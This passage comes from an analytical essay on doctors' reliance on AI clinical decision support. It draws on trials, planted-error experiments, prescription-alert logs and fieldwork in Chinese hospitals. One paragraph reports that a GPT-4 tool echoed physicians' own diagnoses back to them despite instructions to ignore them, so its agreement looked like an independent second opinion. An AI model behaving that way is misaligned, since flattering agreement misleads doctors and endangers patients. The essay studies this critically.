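Suppose that Mrs Lin, the invented patient with the cough, later has a mild stroke, and that her record still mentions neither her irregular heartbeat nor her warfarin. The software classifies the cause as a narrowed artery and recommends aspirin and clopidogrel, a standard combination after a mild stroke. If the neurologist accepts this without asking about her heart, she may go home on two antiplatelet drugs while still taking warfarin, with a high risk of bleeding. Her care would still count as correct in the quality score, because she received the two drugs she was eligible for according to her record, and without a recorded heart condition she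 was not eligible for an anticoagulant.

A neurologist who asked the patient about her medicines would learn that she was taking warfarin and would be right to reject the software's advice, but that decision might be counted as an omission in the score.

### Trials with other kinds of outcome

*Effect of an artificial intelligence-assisted tool on non-valvular atrial fibrillation anticoagulation management* (Ru, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned cluster randomised trial of software for a smaller part of the same care. The software helps general practitioners use anticoagulants to treat atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat that Mrs Lin has. The researchers, based in Shanghai, presumed that general practitioners lack both knowledge of the condition and enthusiasm for treating it.

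Their protocol reports no results. Besides the quality of care, the costs and the benefits to patients, the researchers wanted to know whether the general practitioners themselves became better at managing atrial fibrillation, which the stroke trial's registered outcomes don't cover. To show this, they would need to test the doctors with the software switched off.

Such a trial would also include general practitioners, whom GOLDEN BRIDGE II left out. They would probably benefit more from good advice than hospital neurologists do and be less likely to recognise bad advice, so the stroke trial's average result doesn't reliably predict the software's effect in primary care.

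Researchers have also tested computer-aided colonoscopy in Chinese hospitals. The software marks a suspected polyp on the live picture from inside the bowel, and the doctor can look at the marked spot at once. A wrong mark usually leads to a delay of a few seconds or the unnecessary removal of harmless tissue. Trials of such software typically count the growths that doctors find, which is quicker to measure than cancers prevented. A stroke recommendation is much harder to check on the spot, because the neurologist cannot see that day whether the drug prevented a stroke. Good results in colonoscopy are therefore weak evidence that doctors will catch bad advice about drugs.

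### Harm inside a better average

GOLDEN BRIDGE II tested the software and training together, and neurologists who had both did better than neurologists alone. The result reflects how the doctors actually used the advice, whether sensibly or not. A hospital like those in the trial could reasonably expect its average stroke patient to benefit from the same combination.

The average still combines patients whom the advice helped with any whom it harmed. Per 10,000 patients, the software group had about 105 fewer events than the comparison group. The advice may have prevented 105 events and caused none, but the trial's result would be the same if good advice prevented 125 events and bad advice caused 20. In a hypothetical case, bad advice would cause 20 events if the software gave it for 500 of the 10,000 patients, doctors followed it every time, and following it doubled those patients' risk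 from 4% to 8%.

In that case, doctors who caught all the wrong advice would have prevented another 20 events without any improvement to the software. To find this out, researchers would have to identify the 500 patients. Specialists who didn't know the outcomes could reread a sample of records and decide where the advice was wrong. Researchers could then compare those patients' outcomes with those of similar patients in the comparison hospitals. The sample would need to include patients with incomplete records and unusual causes of stroke, because wrong advice is most likely in those cases.

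A good trial result can also encourage deference, which the trial did not measure. Neurologists who know that the system reduced strokes have a better reason to accept its next recommendation, and on average they will be right to do so. But the trial tested the version that hospitals used between 2021 and 2023. According to the American Heart Association's release, the system may need constant updating as guidelines change. If an update introduced a mistake, or a hospital failed to install an update, the doctors who had learned to trust the system would be the least likely to notice.

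## Experiments on how doctors respond to right and wrong advice

An experiment can record what doctors would have decided without the software's advice, which GOLDEN BRIDGE II did not do. The doctor answers a case alone, sees the software's advice, and then gives a final answer. Some of the advice has to be wrong to test whether the doctor resists it. Researchers can write the wrong advice themselves (planted errors) or use mistakes that a real system makes.

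Researchers can plant as many errors in the advice as they need, but a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one the software would make. Using the software's real errors avoids this problem, but a good system makes few of them, so even a large test may contain only a few dozen cases with wrong advice.

### Measuring reliance

The useful cases are those where either the doctor or the software is right, but not both. Suppose Mrs Lin, the invented patient with the cough, has tuberculosis. If her doctor first writes "pneumonia" and the software suggests tuberculosis, the doctor should switch, but if the two diagnoses are reversed, the doctor should keep the original one.

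*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the percentage of cases in which the doctor switched to the right answer when the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the percentage in which the doctor kept the right answer when the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong. A doctor who always copied the AI's advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, while one who ignored it would have the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be high.

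In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with CORA, an LLM tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites passages beside its answer. They chose a model that a clinic could run on its own computers, as many Chinese hospitals do with DeepSeek. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their original answer.

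The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them (a RAIR of 64%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (an RSR of 65%) and gave it up in the other 17, about a third.

Accuracy rose anyway because CORA was right far more often than the physicians when they disagreed. Even if the physicians had given up all 48 of those right answers, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly 8 points. A higher average score is therefore poor evidence that doctors can catch the software's mistakes. The same counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87% of decisions, so these physicians, like the radiologists who read scans with PANDA, would have scored higher by accepting all of the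 software's advice.

Doctors can also err by ignoring correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German professional association. Each classified 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing advice that the researchers had made right or wrong. The dermatologists rarely changed their classifications, whether the advice was right or wrong.

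| | Chanda and colleagues | Küper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor first wrong, AI right | 171 | 1,384 |
| Switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 110 (64%) | 139 (10%) |
| Doctor first right, AI wrong | 48 | 569 |
| Kept the right answer (RSR) | 31 (65%) | 487 (86%) |
| Gain in accuracy | 11.8 points | about 1 point |

The dermatologists' RSR of 86% came with little improvement in accuracy. They gained 139 right answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions, or about one percentage point. If they had accepted every suggestion, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points.

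The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why the doctors behaved so differently. CORA's users had to read and judge each passage it gave them, which may have made them more willing to change an answer. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and were doing a task they do every week, and their test took place in 2023, when AI advice was less familiar.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

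Chanda and colleagues found that displaying references works well when CORA's answer is right. When a physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases where at least one citation seemed to support it, compared with 34% where none did.

The same effect did harm when CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23 and switched to a wrong answer in the other 15.

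They had good reason to put more trust in answers that appeared to have support, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. If Mrs Lin's panel cited a guideline on treating pneumonia, the passage could be accurate and up to date, but it would not be evidence that she has pneumonia.

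The 15 of 23 result comes from a small sample, and the confidence interval for keeping the right answer runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, in which case the citation didn't change their minds. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly attach good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations and no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

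Conditions in a clinic could make the effect weaker or stronger. Physicians in the experiment did not see the names of the sources, and a passage labelled as a national guideline might well be more persuasive. They also had to judge every passage, whereas a doctor with patients waiting may only notice that there are references.

### What deference costs in accuracy

The effect of advice on accuracy depends on both rates and on how often each side is right when they disagree:

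Net gain = (cases where only the AI is right × RAIR) − (cases where only the doctor is right × (1 − RSR))

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 10, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 15. In the other 75, they are both right or both wrong. With a RAIR of 65%, the doctor corrects 6.5 errors. If the RSR is also 65%, the doctor gives up 5.25 right answers, for a net gain of about 1 case in 100. If the RSR falls to 35%, roughly the rate for CORA's wrong answers with apparent support, the doctor gives up 9.75 right answers and gets about 3 fewer cases right than without the software. With the same RAIR, the doctor breaks even at an RSR of about 57%.

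If the software is instead better than the doctor, so that it alone is right in 15 cases and the doctor alone in 10, the same RAIR of 65% and poor RSR of 35% give the doctor a net gain of about 3 cases. Equally deferential doctors could therefore become more accurate at one hospital and less accurate at another that installed a smaller, cheaper model.

This arithmetic assumes that doctors keep answers that the AI confirms. This is nearly true for CORA, since the published counts imply that physicians dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with in only 6 of 473 cases. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

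How much a doctor gains by deferring to AI also depends on seniority. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, reports who was right when a doctor and the AI disagreed about a mammogram. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% with senior residents and 55% with consultants. Always accepting the AI's answer in these disagreements would have given junior residents better results than never accepting it, but would have made much less difference for consultants.

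### Tests with doctors in China

In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Chinese hospitals that comes fairly close to measuring deference. Six radiologists read the written findings of 500 brain MRI reports and gave their diagnoses. Six weeks later they did it again, this time also seeing DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and reasoning. Their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and the time per report fell from 61 to 53 seconds.

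Radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of the 500 cases, for the better in 104 and for the worse in 24. Junior radiologists changed their diagnosis in 30% of cases and senior ones in 21%.

Wang and colleagues did not separate the cases in which DeepSeek was wrong, so the 24 bad changes don't measure deference. A radiologist may also read the same findings differently six weeks later, even without help. The juniors may have made more changes because they deferred more or because they had more errors to correct. Most of their changes were right, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference.

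Accuracy improved for every disease except subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, mainly because of the junior doctors' results. They may have accepted wrong advice about it or ignored right advice, and the difference would matter to a hospital that uses such a tool for emergency scans.

Cao's radiologists, who used PANDA, and Xie's seven junior physicians, who used DeepSeek, also answered cases with and without AI. Neither of these tests nor the one on brain MRI reports used planted errors, and none of the three yields an RSR. Other experiments in China may have used planted errors, particularly ones published in Chinese-language journals, but most of the direct evidence on wrong advice comes from abroad.

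### Wrong advice and experience

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and even very experienced ones only 45.5%. The 80% figure includes the help of correct suggestions, so part of each drop comes from losing that help.

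*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a better baseline, because nine readers rated the same 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers at each level, one expert who resisted the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference between the groups.

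Experience therefore seems to protect doctors from wrong advice, though not always. It also affects how much they benefit from good advice. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a contest in which 111 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays without AI and then a different 50 with it. Intermediate and senior radiologists scored higher with the AI, but juniors did not. With PANDA and the brain MRI reports, by contrast, juniors gained the most. The contest compared scores on two different sets of X-rays, so its evidence is loose, but it suggests that juniors do not always benefit.

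Doctors defer to people as well as machines. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whatever the label. A resident who copies a wrong diagnosis from an AI panel might have copied the same diagnosis from a chief physician, but the panel is available for every patient.

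*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with correct advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

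*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The physicians who deferred had therefore asked for the advice, unlike physicians shown a panel that opens by itself. The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points are how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. Physicians with three good recommendations and three bad ones might still have done better than physicians with no recommendations.

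### When errors are rare

Experiments usually plant errors far more often than real systems make them. Planted errors made up 30% of the later mammograms and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on a model that was wrong in only 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 assessments pathologists made with its help. In 12 of the 5,264, the pathologists replaced a right answer with the model's wrong one.

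The 12 harmed assessments were only 0.2% of the total, but they were one in ten of the model's 120 errors. The RSR would be below 90%, because the pathologist was presumably already wrong in some of those 120 cases and had no right answer to lose. Doctors lose right answers for other reasons too. Another 20 assessments got worse with the AI but did not meet the researchers' strict definition of harm.

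It's hard to say how pathologists would behave after a year with such a model, because most of these experiments end within hours, before long habit could have any effect. Someone who meets an error once in 44 assessments has good reason to be less vigilant, and the mammography researchers needed only ten correct suggestions to establish trust.

### Time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25%. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of the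 images and often far off on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

The AI brought the participants' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the decision that matters to the patient is whether the sample is good enough to test, which depends on a 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, a participant moved across that threshold to agree with the AI, and the switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

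Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% found in earlier research. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. The 7% is therefore not the share of wrong advice that people followed, and the rate must be higher among the cases where deference could do harm.

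Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. They seemed to be worse under the countdown, with the final estimate off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be chance, because there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

There is somewhat firmer evidence that people rely on the AI more when they are hurried. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). Someone who first said 20%, saw 40% from the AI and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. More experienced participants moved less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI moved more, and confidence generally rose when the AI was present, so a doctor's confidence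 is a poor guide to whether they checked the AI's estimate.

### Remedies

Four remedies come up repeatedly: asking doctors to decide before they see the advice, explaining the advice, displaying how uncertain it is, and training.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no clear benefit from having doctors decide before seeing the AI's analysis, although deciding first ought to help by giving them an opinion to defend. The trial involved 70 physicians in the United States and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was within the range of chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the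 analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result counts against having doctors decide first only if the advice is as good as it was here. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors mostly benefited from being swayed by it. The trial planted no errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show whether forming an opinion first protects doctors from bad advice. It does show some harm. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

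In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the program, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand, but in only 3% when it had not. The instruction to ignore the physician's answers didn't prevent this. A doctor would take such agreement for a second opinion, though it partly repeats the doctor's own. Hospitals that make doctors enter a provisional diagnosis should therefore store it without passing it to the model.

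Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two earlier experiments in which explanations were a poor safeguard against AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that adding a visual explanation did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. CORA's citations fit this pattern. An explanation helps a doctor reject bad advice only if it reveals the mistake, and a fluent model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

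In one trial, displaying the AI's uncertainty worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 physicians with AI training who worked on six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

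That is the most promising result among the four remedies, with two reservations. The physicians got both cues together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure added anything to the traffic light. The errors were also planted in ChatGPT's answers, so other models had a good chance of detecting them, whereas real errors often come from gaps that models share. For example, if the record omits Mrs Lin's warfarin, three models given that record would all miss it, and the light beside her prescription could be green.

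Training hasn't been enough to stop wrong advice from misleading doctors. All 44 physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course on how LLMs work and how to evaluate their answers critically, yet planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped. China's 2017 norms for diagnostic AI required trainees to take part in cases as well as study theory. Practice on cases with known errors might well teach more than lectures do, because doctors would find out how often they had been fooled, whereas the physicians who used CORA never learned whether any answer was right.

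### How results in Chinese hospitals could differ

Doctors have more time in experiments than in a busy clinic. The American physicians spent over ten minutes on each case, and those in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half, with no patient to examine. A Chinese outpatient visit lasts about six minutes in total. The countdown experiment suggests that doctors in a hurry would rely on the advice more, although ten seconds of artificial time pressure only crudely imitates a morning with forty patients. Rosbach's team also cites research outside medicine in which people under pressure relied on automation less. If doctors have to open the program and type a question, the busiest may not bother, and so would not defer to it at all. A panel that fills in automatically removes that obstacle.

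Deference is probably more common on Chinese wards, where residents often read the software's advice first. If a resident's note already contains the software's diagnosis, the chief physician who reviews it sees the advice before forming an opinion and may not know it came from software. None of these experiments tested this sequence. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving senior doctors residents' notes, some based on wrong advice, and counting how many errors they leave uncorrected.

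Experienced specialists in outpatient clinics at large hospitals may behave more like the German dermatologists, ignoring good software and so gaining little from it. Township doctors, who have less specialist training, would probably follow its advice more often.

The experiments also leave out penalties. In a hospital, fear of being blamed for overriding the software would push doctors to agree with it, but volunteers have little reason to feel that fear. Fear of harming a real patient could instead make doctors check more carefully than volunteers do. Which fear is stronger presumably depends on how the hospital treats doctors who override the software and turn out to be wrong.

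Experiments can test how record-keeping affects doctors' responses to AI advice. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. On the last three, the AI results for 12 of the X-rays were wrong. In one condition, they told the radiologists that the AI results would not be saved for the evaluation. A Chinese hospital could similarly tell half of its doctors that the log records every suggestion they reject.

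Such an experiment would put no patients at risk and need not be expensive, since CORA's physicians finished in 20 to 30 minutes. The main requirement is enough wrong advice. To estimate an RSR of around 65% to within 10 points, researchers need nearly 90 decisions in which the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, and more if each doctor contributes several. At CORA's error rate, that would take over 80 physicians answering 16 questions each. A hospital could use far fewer physicians if it collected its own system's mistakes on past patients and included more of them in the test.

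## What doctors do and say in daily practice

Volunteers in an experiment read the software's advice because the researchers ask them to, but a doctor at work can close the software's window without reading it. It makes sense to find out how often hospital doctors read the advice before asking how often they follow it when it is wrong. The most direct way is to watch them in the consulting room.

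### Six rural clinics in 2019

Early in 2019, all 18 primary-level clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, received Brilliant Doctor, a program that suggests diagnoses and treatments. About six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked all 18 for access for their study, *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), and six agreed. The researchers had no connection with the program's developer or the agency that chose it. They spent ten days observing, for four to six hours a day, and interviewed 22 clinicians.

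The program opened beside the patient's record. As the doctor typed the symptoms, it listed three possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score. One screenshot shows a heart attack at 54% and gastritis at 3%. The program also suggested tests and drugs. A doctor could instead click through about 50 questions on the patient, and the program then filled in the record.

Doctors rarely used the program. Clicking through its questions took at least ten minutes, but a visit lasted two to four. One participant said that a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day. Several patients often crowded into the room at once and interrupted with questions. Doctors coped by asking, typing and thinking at the same time, and had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished typing the symptoms. One doctor gave up on the program's questions after a couple of attempts, partly because some, such as one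 about the patient's marital status, seemed irrelevant.

Most visits didn't require a new diagnosis. About 80% of patients needed a repeat prescription or a referral to a larger hospital, and doctors sped up this work with templates they had made.

Much of the advice was also impossible to follow. None of the six clinics had a CT scanner, and their pharmacies stocked so few drugs that doctors kept handwritten lists of what they could prescribe that week. The program had no link to the laboratory or the pharmacy, and it barely covered injuries or traditional Chinese medicine. One doctor described an elderly man with shortness of breath who might have had pneumonia or emphysema. Even if the program suggested the right scan, the doctor would still refer him to a bigger hospital. A log might record this as rejected advice whether or not the doctor trusted the software.

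Even so, 18 of 20 participants said that the program supported their work. A program can still be helpful if a doctor opens it only once a week for a puzzling case. The participants liked being able to look up drugs and being reminded of diseases they seldom saw. The clinics' presidents helped to recruit them, which may have made some of them more polite, though they complained freely about the lack of training and about a window that could cover the "Save" button.

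Doctors also sometimes deferred to the program. One prescribed a single daily pill of tamsulosin, a prostate drug, because the program gave that dose. Some patients with severe symptoms took two without asking him and reported that this worked well. He read the leaflet only after that, and it allowed one or two.

Many of the clinicians also used the program to check their own diagnoses, and one said he felt more confident when its result matched his. But the doctor usually chose which symptoms to enter, often with a diagnosis already in mind, so a matching result was weaker evidence than a colleague's agreement would have been.

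The study predates LLMs, and some of these obstacles have since shrunk. Software can now turn a conversation into a record, as Wang and colleagues proposed, so a doctor may no longer need to type much to get advice. Weak digital infrastructure and poor training are harder to fix. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, a 2026 study plan, still lists both among the main barriers in rural and low-resource settings. Better software also can't shorten the queue unless it saves doctors more time than it takes to use.

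### What prescription logs record

Wang and colleagues didn't count how often doctors followed the program's advice. Researchers can get such counts from hospital logs, most easily for prescription warnings, because the doctor either changes the order or lets it stand.

*A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports 18 months of logs, ending in July 2015, from 49 inpatient departments. Doctors entered 2.75 million drug orders, and the rules produced 18,666 alerts, or about one for every 147 orders. Doctors overrode 15% of the alerts, a low rate compared with research cited by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians ignored up to 96%. Keeping the list of rules short may have helped.

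Override rates varied widely between rules. Doctors overrode only 22 of 4,938 alerts about the daily dose of ambroxol, a drug that loosens mucus. For esomeprazole, a stomach drug, they overrode 1,239 of 1,261 alerts (98%) about the liquid used to dissolve it. That rule produced 44% of all overrides, and without it the overall override rate would have been 9%. The rule was most likely badly written, although a bad habit shared by all the doctors would produce the same result.

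*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) provides more recent logs from a tertiary specialty hospital, apparently also in China. The hospital's system sorts its alerts into three levels and counts the prescriptions it intercepts.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |
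| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |

Doctors ignored almost every reminder. Many of these were alerts about drugs that didn't seem to match the patient's condition, which the hospital had downgraded to reminders. A doctor may have a good reason for such a prescription but not have entered the second diagnosis that explains it. Even so, a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred is hardly worth displaying.

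The 97% figure for mandatory alerts isn't evidence of deference either. These alerts probably give the doctor little choice, so the figure mostly reflects how the hospital configured the software.

Sometimes a pharmacist is involved as well. *Pre-prescription review system improves prescription safety, efficiency, and cost-effectiveness in pediatric outpatients* describes a children's hospital in Chongqing where software checks each prescription as the doctor enters it, and four pharmacists oversee the process from 8:00 to 17:30 every day. A doctor there who changes an order may be responding to the software, to a pharmacist, or to the possibility that a pharmacist will phone.

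Doctors can also have a financial reason to obey an alert they think is wrong. In Pinggu, insurers could refuse to pay for a prescription that triggered an alert, for example for overuse of antibiotics, and the doctor responsible then had to cover the cost.

### Why one rate can have two explanations

Suppose that doctors at two hospitals override 80 of every 100 warnings. At the first hospital, 80 of the warnings are irrelevant, and the doctors override exactly those. At the second, only 50 are irrelevant, and the doctors override those plus 30 that could have protected a patient. The logs show an override rate of 80% at both hospitals, although the first group is showing sound judgement and the second has alarm fatigue.

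Acceptance rates have the same weakness. If the software is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor with perfect judgement will accept those 90 suggestions, while a doctor who accepts 90 at random will, on average, accept 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports an experiment in which residents accepted advice that differed from their own diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with 66% for professors. The residents' higher rate does not by itself show deference, because 96% of the diagnoses accepted across all the clinicians were right.

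To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the advice itself. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a South Korean study, assessed both whether drug alerts were clinically appropriate and how physicians responded to them. A Chinese hospital could have two pharmacists review a few hundred alerts, half of them overridden, without knowing how the doctors had responded. The hospital should fix its alert rules if most of the overridden alerts were irrelevant, and find out why doctors dismissed them if many were sound.

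The log also contains clues about doctors' attention. A doctor who dismisses a complicated warning in half a second can't have read it. If doctors override the same type of alert more often late in the morning, or when more patients are waiting, fatigue is a better explanation than judgement. Hospitals already record when patients register and when doctors enter orders, so this comparison would need little new data.

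For diagnostic advice, the hospital also needs to know what the doctor would have done alone. It could hide the panel for randomly chosen patients while the software kept recording its suggestions. If doctors matched the hidden suggestions 85% of the time and the visible ones 87%, the software would be influencing few decisions, despite the high acceptance rate. If the figures were 60% and 87%, the advice would be changing many diagnoses, and specialists could check whether those changes were improvements.

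### Which doctors are willing to use it

Surveys measure opinions. Yu and colleagues surveyed 450 doctors about their willingness to adopt AI decision support. The doctors rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about six factors: the expected benefit to their work, the risks, the support their workplace provides, the influence of colleagues and managers, anxiety about the technology, and their liking for new technology.

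Yu and colleagues then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions instead of estimating the separate effect of each. It converts each doctor's average rating into a degree of membership in a group, such as "doctors who like new technology". A rating of 5 makes the doctor a full member, 3 is the midpoint and 1 is full non-membership. The researchers can then ask whether a condition is necessary, meaning that willing doctors almost always have it:

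Necessity score = (sum of the overlaps between condition and willingness) ÷ (sum of willingness)

Each doctor's overlap is the smaller of the two memberships. A doctor who is 0.8 willing and 0.6 fond of new technology adds 0.6 to the numerator and 0.8 to the denominator. Researchers usually call a condition necessary if the resulting ratio exceeds 0.9.

Only liking new technology passed this test, and only in primary and secondary hospitals, where it scored 0.93. In tertiary hospitals it scored 0.86 and expecting a benefit scored 0.88, so neither passed.

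The analysis found six combinations of factors that went with doctors' willingness in tertiary hospitals and three in smaller ones. All nine included an expected benefit, a liking for new technology, or both. In smaller hospitals, the combination that covered the largest number of willing doctors included both, along with encouragement from colleagues and managers. In another combination, a liking for new technology and good workplace support were enough without any particular expectation of benefit.

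Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors in smaller hospitals will actively adopt the software only if they have enough support. Their survey doesn't show that support is necessary, because two of the three combinations for these hospitals don't require it and its necessity score was only 0.76. Support probably still helps, as the untrained clinicians in Pinggu would agree.

A bigger problem is that so many respondents were willing to use AI. In tertiary hospitals, 17 of the 18 combinations of conditions common enough to analyse counted as leading to willingness. The exception was 24 doctors with none of the six conditions. Another 32 had all six, including a high sense of risk and anxiety about the technology, and still counted as willing. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what would make a doctor refuse, perhaps because doctors who dislike AI tend not to fill in online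 questionnaires about it.

Being willing to use the software is also different from being willing to follow its suggestions. A doctor who is enthusiastic about the software may check every suggestion, while a reluctant user may accept whatever appears in order to finish the visit.

### What doctors report about use and responsibility

More recent surveys cover actual use, though they still rely on doctors' own reports. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey of general practitioners in Zhejiang, a wealthy eastern province, in which 64.3% said they were actively using DeepSeek. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding of low use for clinical records, because a doctor could use DeepSeek every day to look up drugs but never to draft a note.

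In the Zhejiang survey, 54.4% of respondents saw DeepSeek as a collaborative tool for making decisions and not as a replacement for clinicians. But a doctor who questions the model's answers and one who copies them could both call it collaboration. Researchers would learn more by asking doctors what they did the last time the model's answer differed from theirs, and how they knew which was right. They could then compare the responses with the system's log.

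A doctor interviewed in Pinggu said that his patients forgave him when a prescription didn't work, because they knew him and knew he meant well. He expected them to complain if the program prescribed the drug directly, and he wondered who would then be responsible. The clinicians there thought doctors should always check the program's advice, because doctors are responsible for the treatment. The tamsulosin case shows how easily someone whose colleagues hold this view can skip the check when the advice looks routine.

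Energy Daily quoted an obstetrician named Duan as saying that doctors are "very conservative" as a group and that humans must keep the final decision. Doctors may well be cautious with a new product, but that caution can fade once the product has been right for a year.

An internist at Chuiyangliu Hospital in Beijing, which is testing a system called Agent Hospital, said that AI could help doctors see more patients (Wei, 2026, *Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion*). Seeing more patients would help people who struggle to get an appointment, but it would leave doctors no extra time to check the AI's advice.

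### The dispute over junior doctors

Wei's article is mainly about Zhang Wenhong, a Shanghai infectious-disease specialist who became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. Zhang opposes building AI into hospital record systems because young doctors might never learn to judge its answers, a position he repeated at a forum in Hong Kong on 10 January 2026. He uses AI himself and says he can tell when it is wrong, but he fears that doctors in training will treat its output as the standard answer.

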